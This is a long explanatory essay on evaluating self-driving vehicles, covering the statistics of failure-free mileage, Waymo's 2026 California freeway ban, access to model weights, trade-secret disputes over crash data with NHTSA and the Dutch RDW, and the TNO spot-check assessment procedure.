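Any evaluator who relies on counting failures runs into a statistical limit. The formula for the simulated pedestrians also works for miles, if a vehicle has the same chance *p* of a failure in every mile and each mile is independent of the others. When (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of *n* miles without a failure, is 5 per cent,

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

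After *n* failure-free miles, an evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence here means that a vehicle with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing those miles without a failure. It doesn't mean that the tested vehicle has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

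By the same formula, the Tesla's ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent even if they had been a random sample.

About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles are no more deadly, a manufacturer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, according to a RAND Corporation study quoted in *Certified Control* (2021). A fleet of 1,500 robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would need more than three years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

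Knowledge of the design can reduce the mileage. Zhao and colleagues combine road testing with what assessors already have reason to believe, for example from checks on a simple backup system that stops the car. Where those beliefs leave room for doubt, their method makes the least favourable assumption. If assessors begin with confidence *θ* that the true failure rate is no higher than *ε*, it follows from the researchers' theorem that the failure-free mileage needed to be 95 per cent sure of a rate below *p* is approximately

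*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

If the assessors are 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that the vehicle is 100 times safer than an average driver, the formula gives 69 million miles. If they are only 50 per cent confident, it gives 273 million, almost as many as the simple rule.

Good evidence about the design could therefore replace about 200 million miles of driving. But the 90 per cent is a judgement, and assessors who started at 95 per cent would need no driving. Assessors who have seen only the vehicle's behaviour have little basis for choosing either figure.

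### Waymo's miles and the next release

The best real evidence for judging a vehicle by its behaviour comes from Waymo's published comparisons of its robotaxis with human drivers. Waymo reports that its robotaxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human benchmark rate over the same distance. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

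Waymo's total is almost exactly the 275 million miles in the fatality calculation, but the total alone doesn't meet the calculation's requirement, because those miles must include no deaths and the comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together. Waymo's record is strong for serious injuries, which are more common than deaths.

The record is harder to apply to the next software release. *Certified Control* takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistics. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires reliability testing to use the same version of the software, and adds that data from earlier versions is probably unusable for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain the models well enough to show what carries over. If 20 releases had shared Waymo's miles equally, each would have driven about 13.6 million miles. Even if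 a release had no deaths, the rule would then allow for a true death rate up to 20 times the national average.

This seems too strict for an update that corrects a spelling mistake on the passenger's screen. Zhao and colleagues suggest that evidence from earlier versions could carry forward if a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning prevents most accidents, because the overall failure rate may then stay roughly constant while the rest of the software changes. But an evaluator can use this argument only after checking the design to confirm that the update did not change the safety system. Confidence in the developers is a poor substitute for this check. In one of the researchers' examples, assessors are 80 per cent confident that a new version is safer than the old one, yet the new version needs 170 million miles of testing, compared with 69 million for the old one.

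Another approach is to treat the releases as the sample. If a company has issued 20 releases and none was dangerous, the formula with *n* = 20 still gives an upper bound of 14 per cent on the chance that the next one will be dangerous. Even this bound assumes that the company develops each release in much the same way and would have noticed a dangerous one. The miles driven with those 20 releases are good evidence about the company's past work, but they don't increase the number of releases in the sample.

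Waymo doesn't base its release decisions on the mileage either. It evaluates the system's readiness with the methods in its safety case and describes the mileage data as "retrospective validation".

More detailed logs would make the record more useful. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a car's planned move. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, intervening needlessly twice and allowing a dangerous move twice. An evaluator who knows only the total number of errors can't tell how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad found that such incomplete data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when evaluators try to use it cautiously.

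They recommend that each entry record the software version, the driving conditions and the data the monitor received. Without that data, nobody can check the interventions. If a car brakes and nothing happens, an evaluator has to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked.

### Three robotaxis in a construction zone

In November 2026, California showed that a regulator can restrict automated vehicles on the basis of their behaviour alone. On 5 November, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from freeways from 11 November. The DMV cited "recurring incursions"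 into construction zones that had continued despite corrective actions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo said that the incidents near the Route 101 construction site involved no collisions or injuries.

Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt in California in 2026.

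This did not show up in the mileage record. The record counts crashes, so a fleet could enter an empty construction site every week without changing its crash rate. Its human benchmark also leaves out freeways.

The Michigan tests, as the researchers ran them, would also have missed the problem. Their 14 skills include passing a stopped vehicle that partly blocks a lane, but not recognising a closed road, and the Driving Intelligence Test counts only collisions. A black-box tester could easily fix this by using cheap cones to close a lane on any track and counting entry into that lane as a failure, whether or not the car hits anything.

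The three cars also suggest that miles may not be independent, as assumed. If the cars ran the same software and met the same cones, their mistakes were close to one mistake repeated three times, much as the 3,000 simulated encounters involved only 30 pedestrians.

The DMV didn't need to know the cause of the entries to stop the cars, but it has more reason to want to know before it lets them return. The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Several faults could have sent a car into the closure. The cameras may have missed the cones, the system may have detected them but trusted a map that showed the lane as open, or it may have followed the vehicle in front. Fixing one of these faults wouldn't fix the others, and earlier corrections had already failed to end the incursions.

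When a vehicle mishandles a closure marked with cones, its logs would be the quickest way to find out whether the fault is in detection or planning. If the logs list every cone, the cameras detected them and the fault is in the planning. The evaluator can then test the repair by staging closures where the map is out of date, which would be a much harder test than a dozen ordinary closures. For a system built from separate modules, an evaluator could probably do all this without inspecting the inside of the models.

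### Whether seeing the weights would help

An end-to-end system may not have a list of cones to log, because nothing between the camera images and the driving decision has to correspond to an object that a person would recognise. In its October 2026 paper, Japan listed concerns about reproducing these systems' behaviour and finding the causes of accidents, but it also credited them with flexible responses to traffic and lower costs, because they depend less on detailed maps, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities will probably see more of these systems because of those advantages.

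If an end-to-end robotaxi drove into a construction zone, an authority might ask for the model's weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Reading them would be nearly useless, because no single number represents an object such as a traffic cone.

Running the model would be much more useful. An evaluator with the weights, the surrounding software and the recorded sensor data could replay the moment when the car entered the closure. If the software makes random choices, the evaluator would also need the random seed, and small differences between computers could still change the result. But the replay would be far easier to repeat than a run on a track.

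The evaluator could then change one thing at a time, for example by removing cones from the image or making the scene brighter. If the car stops for cones but drives past the thin plastic posts that some road crews use, the evaluator knows what triggers the mistake and can test other closures marked with posts. A tester on a track could find this too, but it might take weeks.

An evaluator who knows what triggers a failure may still not know its cause. The developers may have trained the model on thousands of recordings with cones and only a few with posts. An evaluator would find that in the training data and the company's development records, which may be more useful than the weights for deciding whether a repair will last. If the company only adds recordings of posts from one road, the model may learn to recognise that road rather than the posts.

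Full access also has limits. A model can learn to behave normally until a particular pattern appears, such as a sticker on a sign, and researchers have no reliable way to find every such hidden trigger, even with the model's weights. An authority that required every applicant to hand over a copy of its weights would have to protect valuable secrets and still run most of the other tests.

An evaluator could more reasonably demand to run the exact version the company intends to sell, on inputs the evaluator chooses. The evaluator doesn't have to keep a copy if someone can arrange safe access. For a modular system, an authority could begin with behaviour tests, the safety case and logs, and ask to run the model only if those leave an important question open. For an end-to-end system, it should arrange replays before approval, because the logs may explain little.

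Japan proposed that governments first identify the problems specific to end-to-end systems, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the rules. The drafting group has listed the subject for its second phase. An authority that receives an application before the rules are amended could start by asking the company to replay one of its own near misses. If the company's engineers can't reproduce the system's decision even with full access to the system and its data, the authority has good reason to refuse approval, because nobody could establish after a crash whether a repair had worked.

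## What counts as confidential, and from whom it is kept

A company that shows an approval authority a recording of a near miss will usually ask it not to share the recording. Companies make the same request about much of what they submit, from source code to fleet size. Some of these requests are well founded and others are weak, often depending on who would see the information.

### The trade-secret test, item by item

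European and American laws define a trade secret in much the same way. The information must be secret, meaning that people in the trade don't generally know it and can't easily find it out. It must be valuable because it is secret. Its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as limiting access and having outsiders sign non-disclosure agreements. Information that would merely embarrass the company if it came out doesn't qualify.

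The table applies this test to what the robotaxi company might submit, assuming that the company guards all of it carefully.

| Item | Strength of the claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Strong | A rival could copy years of work |
| Model weights | Strong | A rival with the file could run the driving model without paying to train it |
| Sensor details | Mixed | Anyone can look at the sensors on a parked car, but not at the software that combines their signals |
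| Scenario collection | Strong for the whole, weak for single scenarios | Every developer knows that vans cut in, but the full selection took years of driving to assemble |
| Test results | Weak for totals, stronger for logs | A total of 980 passes in 1,000 runs doesn't show how the car works, while a log of every run shows which problems the company hasn't solved |
| Safety case | Mixed | The claims and pass marks reveal little, but the analyses behind them describe the design |
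| Crash reports | Weak for the event, disputed for the software version | Other road users saw the crash and the police may have recorded it |
| Remote-operation figures | Moderate | Staff numbers reveal costs, but little about the technology |

Several of these items contain both kinds of information. If 20 pages of a 600-page safety case describe the braking software, the company should black out those pages and leave the rest readable. Claims to confidentiality also weaken with age. In one submission to NHTSA, Tesla asked for confidential treatment "in perpetuity". That is hard to justify for, say, a list of faults in software that a company replaced years ago.

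Remote-operation figures are a harder case. A rival that knows one assistant looks after 15 robotaxis can work out roughly what the company spends on staff per ride. The authority still needs this ratio, because several stranded vehicles may call at once. The public could learn most of what matters from a different figure, such as how long a stranded vehicle waits for an answer, which reveals much less about costs.

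Even the size of a fleet can be kept from the public. In July 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla about its robotaxi service in Austin, including how many vehicles it was operating. According to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025), Tesla requested confidential treatment for its response, and no public version was available. The claim that fleet size is a trade secret looks weak, because someone who watched the streets for long enough could estimate it. Without that number, outsiders have trouble turning a count of a company's crashes into a crash rate.

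### Five audiences

A company may want to keep information from the authority, the authority's outside testers (technical services), authorities in other countries, competitors or the public. The risks differ greatly among these groups. Neither the authority nor a technical service sells cars, but a technical service may test for a rival the following month, so the company has more reason to ask which of the service's staff will read the file.

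Authorities in other countries can ask for the information behind an approval, but each new recipient adds a risk of leaks, and each country has its own law on public access to government records. Competitors could use the information to catch up. The public includes passengers and cyclists, as well as the researchers and journalists who might check the authority's work.

Only the authority and its testers need to see the vehicle's design to evaluate it. Similarly, American regulators could use crash reports whether or not anyone else read them. The duty to report crashes helped them build the case for the 2023 recall of Tesla's Autopilot, according to MPR News (2025), and Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, described seeing "crash after crash after crash" in the data.

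Most disputes are about disclosure to competitors and the public. Waymo gave California's motor vehicle department its permit application, then sued to keep parts of it from a third party who had requested it. Tesla sends NHTSA complete crash reports but contests their publication. The law can rarely give the public a document while keeping it from competitors, because they can read whatever a newspaper receives, and the person requesting it may be acting for one of them.

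A company's fear of publication can still affect what it tells the authority. In April 2025, a Tesla employee asked RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document. The employee wrote that Tesla could not provide more information "until this matter is clarified". Reuters obtained the correspondence through a public-records request and describes it in *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*.

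### European secrecy duties and the Dutch review

Approval authorities in the EU work under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the main type-approval law. EU law requires them to protect manufacturers' trade secrets and binds the staff of technical services to professional secrecy, except towards the authority. National law on public records determines what an outsider can obtain. The authority decides first, and a requester who disagrees can object and go to court.

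RDW's approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in April 2026 shows how much an authority can withhold under these rules. FSD steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road, so it is a driver-assistance system, not an ADS. RDW would apply the same secrecy duties to a robotaxi.

According to RDW's published outline of its work, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD, and compared it with data from recent Teslas without the system. RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

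This describes a substantial effort but gives no results. RDW told Reuters that releasing details of how it evaluated the system would violate Tesla's commercial secrets, but did not explain how releasing its test results or conclusions could do so. In April it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June "at least as safe". Outsiders can't tell whether the wording changed because the evidence did.

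RDW has a strong case under the trade-secret test for withholding Tesla's design documents, but a weak one for withholding the totals from its own tests. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has worked on European automated-driving rules, told Reuters he saw no reason why details of the testing and of the system's performance couldn't be public. RDW says it makes its own decisions about secrecy and has withheld nothing at Tesla's request, which would mean it could choose to publish more.

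RDW gave other authorities some of its test information. Six of them, including those of Germany, Norway and Denmark, told Reuters that they couldn't release data on FSD's testing or performance either. Traficom (2026), the Finnish authority, discussed the approval with RDW and Tesla, and in June was still deciding whether to recognise it.

### What American law protects

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information from someone outside government. Companies and regulators call this confidential business information.

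For decades, courts usually treated such information as confidential if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received through the food-stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary.

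This test is easier to meet than the trade-secret test because the information doesn't need to be valuable. It also favors companies that have always been secretive. If one company publishes its crash narratives and another never has, the second has the better claim to confidentiality, even though both sets of narratives contain the same kind of facts.

Under a separate condition that Congress added in 2016, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that the exemption protects. For Exemption 4, courts in Washington have interpreted the required harm as genuine harm to the company's economic or business interests, so some of the older test still applies.

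NHTSA's Chief Counsel decides whether material is confidential. The company marks the passages it wants to protect and submits a letter of justification, a signed certificate, a complete copy and a redacted copy. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (March 2026), for example, covered data on eight reported crashes. Marked material stays confidential until the Chief Counsel rules. Someone who requested the material and disagrees with the outcome can appeal within the agency and then sue, and a company can sue to prevent a release.

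An agency's delay in deciding a confidentiality claim favours the company that made it. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises a case in which a man sought records of NHTSA's oversight of Tesla. NHTSA's rules give it 20 working days after a FOIA request to decide a confidentiality claim, and he argued that claims expire if the agency misses the deadline. The court disagreed and let the agency withhold the records.

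The man also argued that similar information was already public. The court replied that he had to identify the specific information and show that it had been officially disclosed. That is difficult for someone who hasn't seen the withheld documents. The agency must still justify its redactions, but the evidence often comes from the company. In this case, a Tesla engineering director described how carefully the company guarded the material.

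### Waymo's permit application

State agencies follow state public-records law. In early 2021 Waymo applied to California's DMV for a permit to deploy driverless vehicles and marked the application as confidential business information. That October, someone requested the file under California's public-records law. The DMV let Waymo black out what the company considered secret. According to GovTech, this included some of the DMV's own questions.

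The requester challenged the redactions. Waymo agreed to release some of the material, but the DMV said it would have to release everything unless a court ordered otherwise. Waymo sued in January 2022. The court granted a preliminary injunction on 22 February, according to O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior court decision provides roadmap for protecting trade secret information* (2022), and the redactions stayed in place.

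The Superior Court of California gave its reasoning in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022). In California, the owner of a trade secret may refuse to disclose it unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". Waymo had submitted detailed statements explaining each redaction, in which it said the material showed how its vehicles carry out basic driving tasks and interact with support staff. The court had no evidence of fraud or injustice, and it thought Waymo was very likely to win and would be greatly harmed if rivals read the file.

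The ruling is a weak precedent for secrecy. Nobody argued against the redactions, because the DMV did not oppose the injunction and the requester never appeared in court. The judge decided only whether the redactions should stay while the case continued. An opponent could have asked why a regulator's questions were Waymo's secret, or whether it might "work injustice" to hide a vehicle's dependence on remote staff from the people who share the road with it.

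The DMV invited the company to choose the redactions, told it to go to court when somebody objected, and then took no position in the case. This meant the agency didn't have to decide what counted as a trade secret, but it left nobody to represent the public.

### Redacted crash reports

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires American companies to tell the agency about certain crashes in which an ADS or a driver-assistance system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. They have five days to report the most serious. The order took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. A company can claim confidentiality for only three fields on the form: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the written narrative.

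For everything else, NHTSA tells companies in the order that it intends to publish the information and gives "no assurance to you to the contrary", citing the 2019 decision in *Argus Leader*. If confidentiality depends partly on a government promise, a regulator can weaken future confidentiality claims by declining to make that promise.

The order also requires companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow by bracketing the specific words in the narrative that they want to protect. But for most of a year, according to the news site Electrek, Tesla was the only company filing ADS crash reports with every narrative entirely blacked out. Competitors, including Waymo and Zoox, published their narratives.

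In May 2026 Electrek found that Tesla had released all 17 of its ADS narratives. Most described crashes that the automated system had not caused. In at least two, according to Particle's *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*, a remote operator had taken over and crashed at about 8 or 9 mph, in one case into a metal fence and in the other into a construction barricade. Readers of the redacted versions could not have known that a person was driving, nor could they have seen the evidence in Tesla's favour.

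Tesla continued to redact its reports on driver assistance. In 99.9 per cent of its crash reports, it blacks out all three fields that may be redacted. In August 2026 Electrek described one such report, on a fatal crash in which a Model 3 was travelling at 104 mph with driver assistance verified as engaged.

Journalists have worked around the redactions by matching the reports to local news, as in Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two of the matches. In October 2025, one Model 3 stopped in a live freeway lane in Florida and another did so in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both drivers died. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged in each case, but the public versions of the reports redact its account of why the cars stopped.

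The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing fields. Tesla asked the judge to keep them confidential, arguing that rivals could use the data to assess each version of its software and count the crashes linked to each system, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*.

FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarises the court's decision of 25 March 2026. The court held that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's version data and narratives, but had not justified withholding the ODD field, because the harm from releasing it was still in dispute. NHTSA also had not justified redactions in other manufacturers' reports, where it relied mainly on the companies' requests and its own decisions to grant them. The judge considered how each company treats its information rather than industry practice, and also gave weight to NHTSA's practice of "routinely"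 granting Tesla's requests, which Tesla had come to rely on.

NHTSA has therefore allowed more confidentiality in practice than its order suggests. It could strictly apply the instruction about narrow claims, or stop offering confidentiality for some fields when it next revises the order. The ODD field is the obvious one to open first. It records whether the vehicle was operating where its maker designed it to operate, and a rival would learn very little from the entry for one crash. A rival might reconstruct the system's limits from thousands of entries, but drivers need to know those limits anyway.

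Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects to possible redactions in all three fields. The consumer group considers the narratives especially useful to safety researchers.

### The case for secrecy

Companies' main argument is that they won't invest in better systems if rivals can copy them. This is convincing for code, weights and large scenario collections but less so for results, though Tesla's point about software versions shows that results can have commercial value too. Suppose version A of a system has 12 crashes in 60 million miles and version B has 12 in 20 million. Anyone with the versions and mileages can see that B crashes three times as often per mile. A rival could use that in advertising, and a customer could use it to decide whether to install the update.

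The same number is valuable to both for the same reason, so redaction can't give it to one and withhold it from the other. When a figure measures danger to people outside the company, publishing it seems reasonable despite the competitive harm. Companies lose customers when their crash-test ratings are bad, but few people think that justifies hiding the ratings. The court in the Post's case could not make that trade-off, because FOIA's Exemption 4 does not depend on how useful the information would be to the public.

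Security is a separate reason for secrecy, and would apply even if every competitor already had the information. A list of situations in which a robotaxi fails to detect a cyclist could help somebody cause a crash. Model weights could help an attacker design a sticker that makes the system misread a road sign. But security justifies secrecy mostly until the company has fixed the fault, and it is a weak reason to hide a failure rate or a description of a past crash.

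Companies and some regulators also argue that secrecy encourages candour, because engineers write more vaguely when they expect their memos to be published. Tesla's message to RDW in April 2025 shows that a company may hold back information until it has an assurance. But the company needs the certificate, and the authority can refuse an application that lacks evidence. In the United States, crash reports are compulsory, with penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, so NHTSA doesn't depend on companies' goodwill. The candour argument is strongest for information that no rule requires, such as an engineer's doubts about a test that the vehicle passed.

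### The case for publication

Outside checking finds mistakes. In 2026 Reuters examined Tesla's claims that FSD was up to ten times safer than human drivers and found that several of the underlying comparisons were invalid. Correspondence obtained through public-records requests showed that Tesla had presented the inflated figures to European regulators (Reuters, *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, 2026). The Dutch minister responsible replied that the figures were open to question but that RDW had not based its approval on them (Reuters, *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*).

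If the minister is right, the authority did its job without outside help. But the public was still misled, because Tesla could publish its favourable numbers while the authorities kept theirs confidential. Norway's road authority had seen the Dutch data and told drivers in emails that Tesla's statistics made the cars look safer than the Dutch data did. It would not release the Dutch figures, so drivers could not compare the two.

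Critics of publication reply that outsiders misread raw data. A company with a large fleet will have more crashes than one with a small fleet, and a headline may not mention the mileage. This is a good reason to publish mileage alongside crashes. Tesla's 17 narratives are some evidence that more detail can also correct a bad impression.

The other argument for publication is consent, because robotaxis affect pedestrians who, unlike passengers, have not chosen to use them. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, complained to Reuters that the public has to trust that authorities "have done their homework". Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) urged governments not to recognise the Dutch approval until somebody other than the manufacturer had publicly answered ETSC's questions.

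One reply is that people consent through their governments, as they do to new aircraft and medicines, and that few would read a safety case anyway. Surveys don't settle the matter. Consumer Reports found in January 2026 that 89 per cent of Americans want companies to be required to report collisions and other safety incidents, but it asked about reporting to regulators, not to the public. Still, elected politicians can hold an authority to account only if they know what it decided and why. Members of the Dutch parliament had no published test results to refer to when they questioned the minister about FSD in June.

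In its follow-up to that debate, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but it did not define a relevant incident. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free driving, the record would support a rate below one incident per 8 million kilometres, for the car and its attentive driver together. That is useful evidence if RDW counts every crash with an injury, but almost worthless if it counts only deaths, because drivers with the average American death rate would be expected to cause only about 0.16 deaths over that distance. RDW could clarify this with a one-sentence definition, without revealing anything to competitors about how the system drives.

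## Procedures that test a vehicle without taking its design

In some assessment procedures, the company keeps its design documents, so the authority can't leak them or be required to release them under a public-records request. The authority checks the company's claims in other ways, such as repeating some of its tests or reading its analyses on the company's premises. These procedures protect secrets better than handing over the whole file would, but the authority has to take more on trust.

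### The TNO procedure

*Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) describes how to assess a vehicle when the company won't disclose even its detailed test results and the assessor can't practically repeat every test. The authority sets the requirements and makes the decision. The assessor, which the UN rules call a technical service, checks the vehicle and advises the authority. The procedure was developed at TNO, the organisation behind the StreetWise scenario database, for deciding whether a vehicle may be tested on public roads. The researchers also suggested it as a starting point for type approval.

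The company first derives a list of tests from the vehicle's ODD, because it built the vehicle and should know what the vehicle has to handle. Each test specifies what the assessor wants to find out, the conditions, the measurement and the acceptable result. For example, one test might have a pedestrian step out 25 metres ahead of the robotaxi while it is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road, and measure how far short of the pedestrian it stops.

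The assessor doesn't have time to write a complete list of tests for every applicant, so it describes the range of situations it expects and looks for gaps in the applicant's list. If the city has trams and no test includes one, the applicant has to revise the list. The researchers admit they have no settled way to show that a list covers the whole ODD.

The company then runs the tests by any method it likes, in practice mostly simulation. It reports each result as "fail", "acceptable", "fair" or "good", according to limits set for that test. In the pedestrian test, a vehicle might fail if it stops less than 0.5 metres from the pedestrian, and be rated acceptable up to 1 metre, fair up to 2 metres and good beyond that. The assessor doesn't see when the system detected the pedestrian or how hard it braked.

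Next, the assessor chooses tests to repeat with the real vehicle. It repeats a test if the company gave no result or the result looks inconsistent, and it repeats others as spot checks. A company that leaves out too many results fails automatically. The assessor runs no simulations of its own, because it would need a model of the vehicle, which the researchers expected companies to refuse to provide.

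A vehicle that scores "acceptable" passes the test but receives a non-conformity, quality management's term for a shortcoming the company should address. A vehicle also receives one if the assessor's result is worse than the company's. The assessor can record smaller concerns as observations. If the vehicle fails a test, the assessor advises the authority to refuse or restrict approval. For example, a vehicle that fails only in low light might be allowed to drive from sunrise to sunset.

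A vehicle that barely passes every test would probably fail some of them if the assessor repeated them. The procedure therefore starts each vehicle with a number of points, for example 100, deducts one to three for each non-conformity, and fails the vehicle if it runs out. The starting number would have to depend on the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, 34 serious non-conformities would use up 100 points, but with 14 tests a vehicle could lose at most 42.

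A vehicle that passes may drive on public roads while the company uploads detailed driving data. The data can reveal situations missing from the test list, or changes in traffic such as a new kind of scooter. De Gelder and Op den Camp argue that an imperfect assessment method shouldn't keep a vehicle off the road if tests show it is safe in all currently known conditions.

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) is more critical of a similar arrangement in the EU's rules for automated vehicles. Eriksson finds that type approval never resolves the uncertainties and leaves them to be managed after the vehicles are on the market, which makes the public subjects of "a continuously extended laboratory". This description is fair, but no authority could avoid the problem entirely, because some faults only appear after millions of miles. An authority can limit the harm by starting with a small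 fleet. If the first 20 robotaxis drive in one district, an overlooked fault will probably endanger fewer people before somebody notices it.

### The researchers' example

The researchers illustrate the procedure with an imaginary vehicle and 14 tests in four groups. The assessor repeats six of them.

In the first group of four tests, the assessor repeats one and agrees with the company's rating of "good". It accepts the other three results without repeating the tests. One of those three is only "acceptable", so the vehicle receives a non-conformity.

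The vehicle also passes all four tests in the second group. In one, the assessor's result is worse than the company's, which leads to another non-conformity. In another, the assessor records an observation, perhaps because the vehicle behaved erratically without endangering anyone.

The third group has three tests. In one, the assessor's result is only "acceptable" and is worse than the company reported, so the assessor issues a single non-conformity for both reasons. In another, the assessor's result is better than the company's. There is no penalty for this, because the company may have reported its worst case, such as a run in which the system was slow to detect an object. In the remaining test, the company reports a fail, so the assessor has no reason to repeat it.

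In the last group, the vehicle receives a non-conformity for another "acceptable" result and fails a test that the company had reported as a pass.

The vehicle receives 12 passes, two fails, four non-conformities and one observation. The two fails could lead to a refusal, restrictions or a demand for improvements. The vehicle would lose at most 12 points for the non-conformities.

The procedure should treat the mismatches more seriously. In three of the six repeated tests, the company's rating was too favourable. If the assessor chose those six at random, perhaps half of the company's other ratings are also too favourable, and deducting a few points would be far too mild a response. If it chose them because they looked suspicious, they are much weaker evidence about the rest. An assessor should therefore keep its random checks separate from its targeted ones. If several random checks disagree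 with the company's results, it should stop the assessment until the company can explain why.

### What random spot checks can show

Suppose that a share *p* of the company's results are misreported, whether because of dishonesty or an inaccurate simulator. If the assessor repeats *m* tests chosen at random, the chance that it repeats at least one misreported test is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

| Share of results misreported | 20 repeats | 59 repeats | 598 repeats |
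|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 64% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 per cent | 10% | 26% | 95% |

At the earlier assumed price of €250 a run and a rate of 40 runs a day, 59 repeats would take a day and a half and cost about €15,000, which is cheap for catching a company that misreports one result in 20. To be equally confident of catching a company that misreports one in 200, the authority would need 15 days and about €150,000.

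If the company submits 1,000 results, 0.5 per cent is only five tests. But those five could all involve cyclists in the rain, and the formula gives them no extra weight. The assessor can improve its chances of catching such errors by repeating more of the tests in which a mistake would be most dangerous. Suppose all five misreported results are among 100 tests with pedestrians and cyclists. If the assessor repeats 59 of those 100, it has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. This is higher than the formula's 95 per cent because the assessor never draws the same test twice, which matters when it repeats more than half of them.

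The calculation assumes that the company can't predict the assessor's choices. If assessors usually choose tests that are easy to stage, a dishonest company can misreport the difficult ones. The assessor should draw the tests at random only after the company has submitted all its results, and the company must not change the software in between.

The assessor also has to be able to stage the tests. If 300 of the 1,000 are too dangerous or complicated for a track, even perfect repeats of the others give no direct evidence about those 300. Those results probably come from simulation alone, so they may well be the least reliable in the file.

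Finally, repeating a misreported test has to expose the error. A robotaxi that brakes late only half the time may brake normally when the assessor tries it. If 5 per cent of results were misreported and each repeat had only an even chance of exposing the error, the chance of catching at least one in 59 repeated tests would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. Running each test several times would help but take more track time.

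An honest company can fail a spot check too. If a result lies close to the boundary between two ratings, a slightly colder road can push it into the lower one. If this happens in 2 per cent of repeats, the chance of at least one mismatch in 59 repeats is 70 per cent. The assessor should rerun the test before drawing conclusions about the company.

### What the ratings hide

A rating shows which range a result falls into but not where in that range. Suppose the robotaxi used to stop 6 metres short of the pedestrian on a wet road, and after an update it stops 2.1 metres short. Both results are rated "good", so the assessor would not see that the vehicle had lost almost two-thirds of its margin. If the simulator underestimates wet stopping distances by 1.6 metres, as in the earlier braking example, the real vehicle stops only half a metre short.

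The authority could require companies to report any result that has become much worse since the last release, even if the rating is the same. This would reveal little about the design and would show the assessor which tests to repeat.

The authority also has to decide how to rate a vehicle from repeated runs of the same test. If the robotaxi stops safely in 99 runs and hits the pedestrian in one, its average result might be "good" but its worst result is a fail. Two companies could report the same performance differently without either lying. For collisions, the worst run seems the better choice, provided every company does the same number of runs. Otherwise, a company that tests more would be more likely to record a failure.

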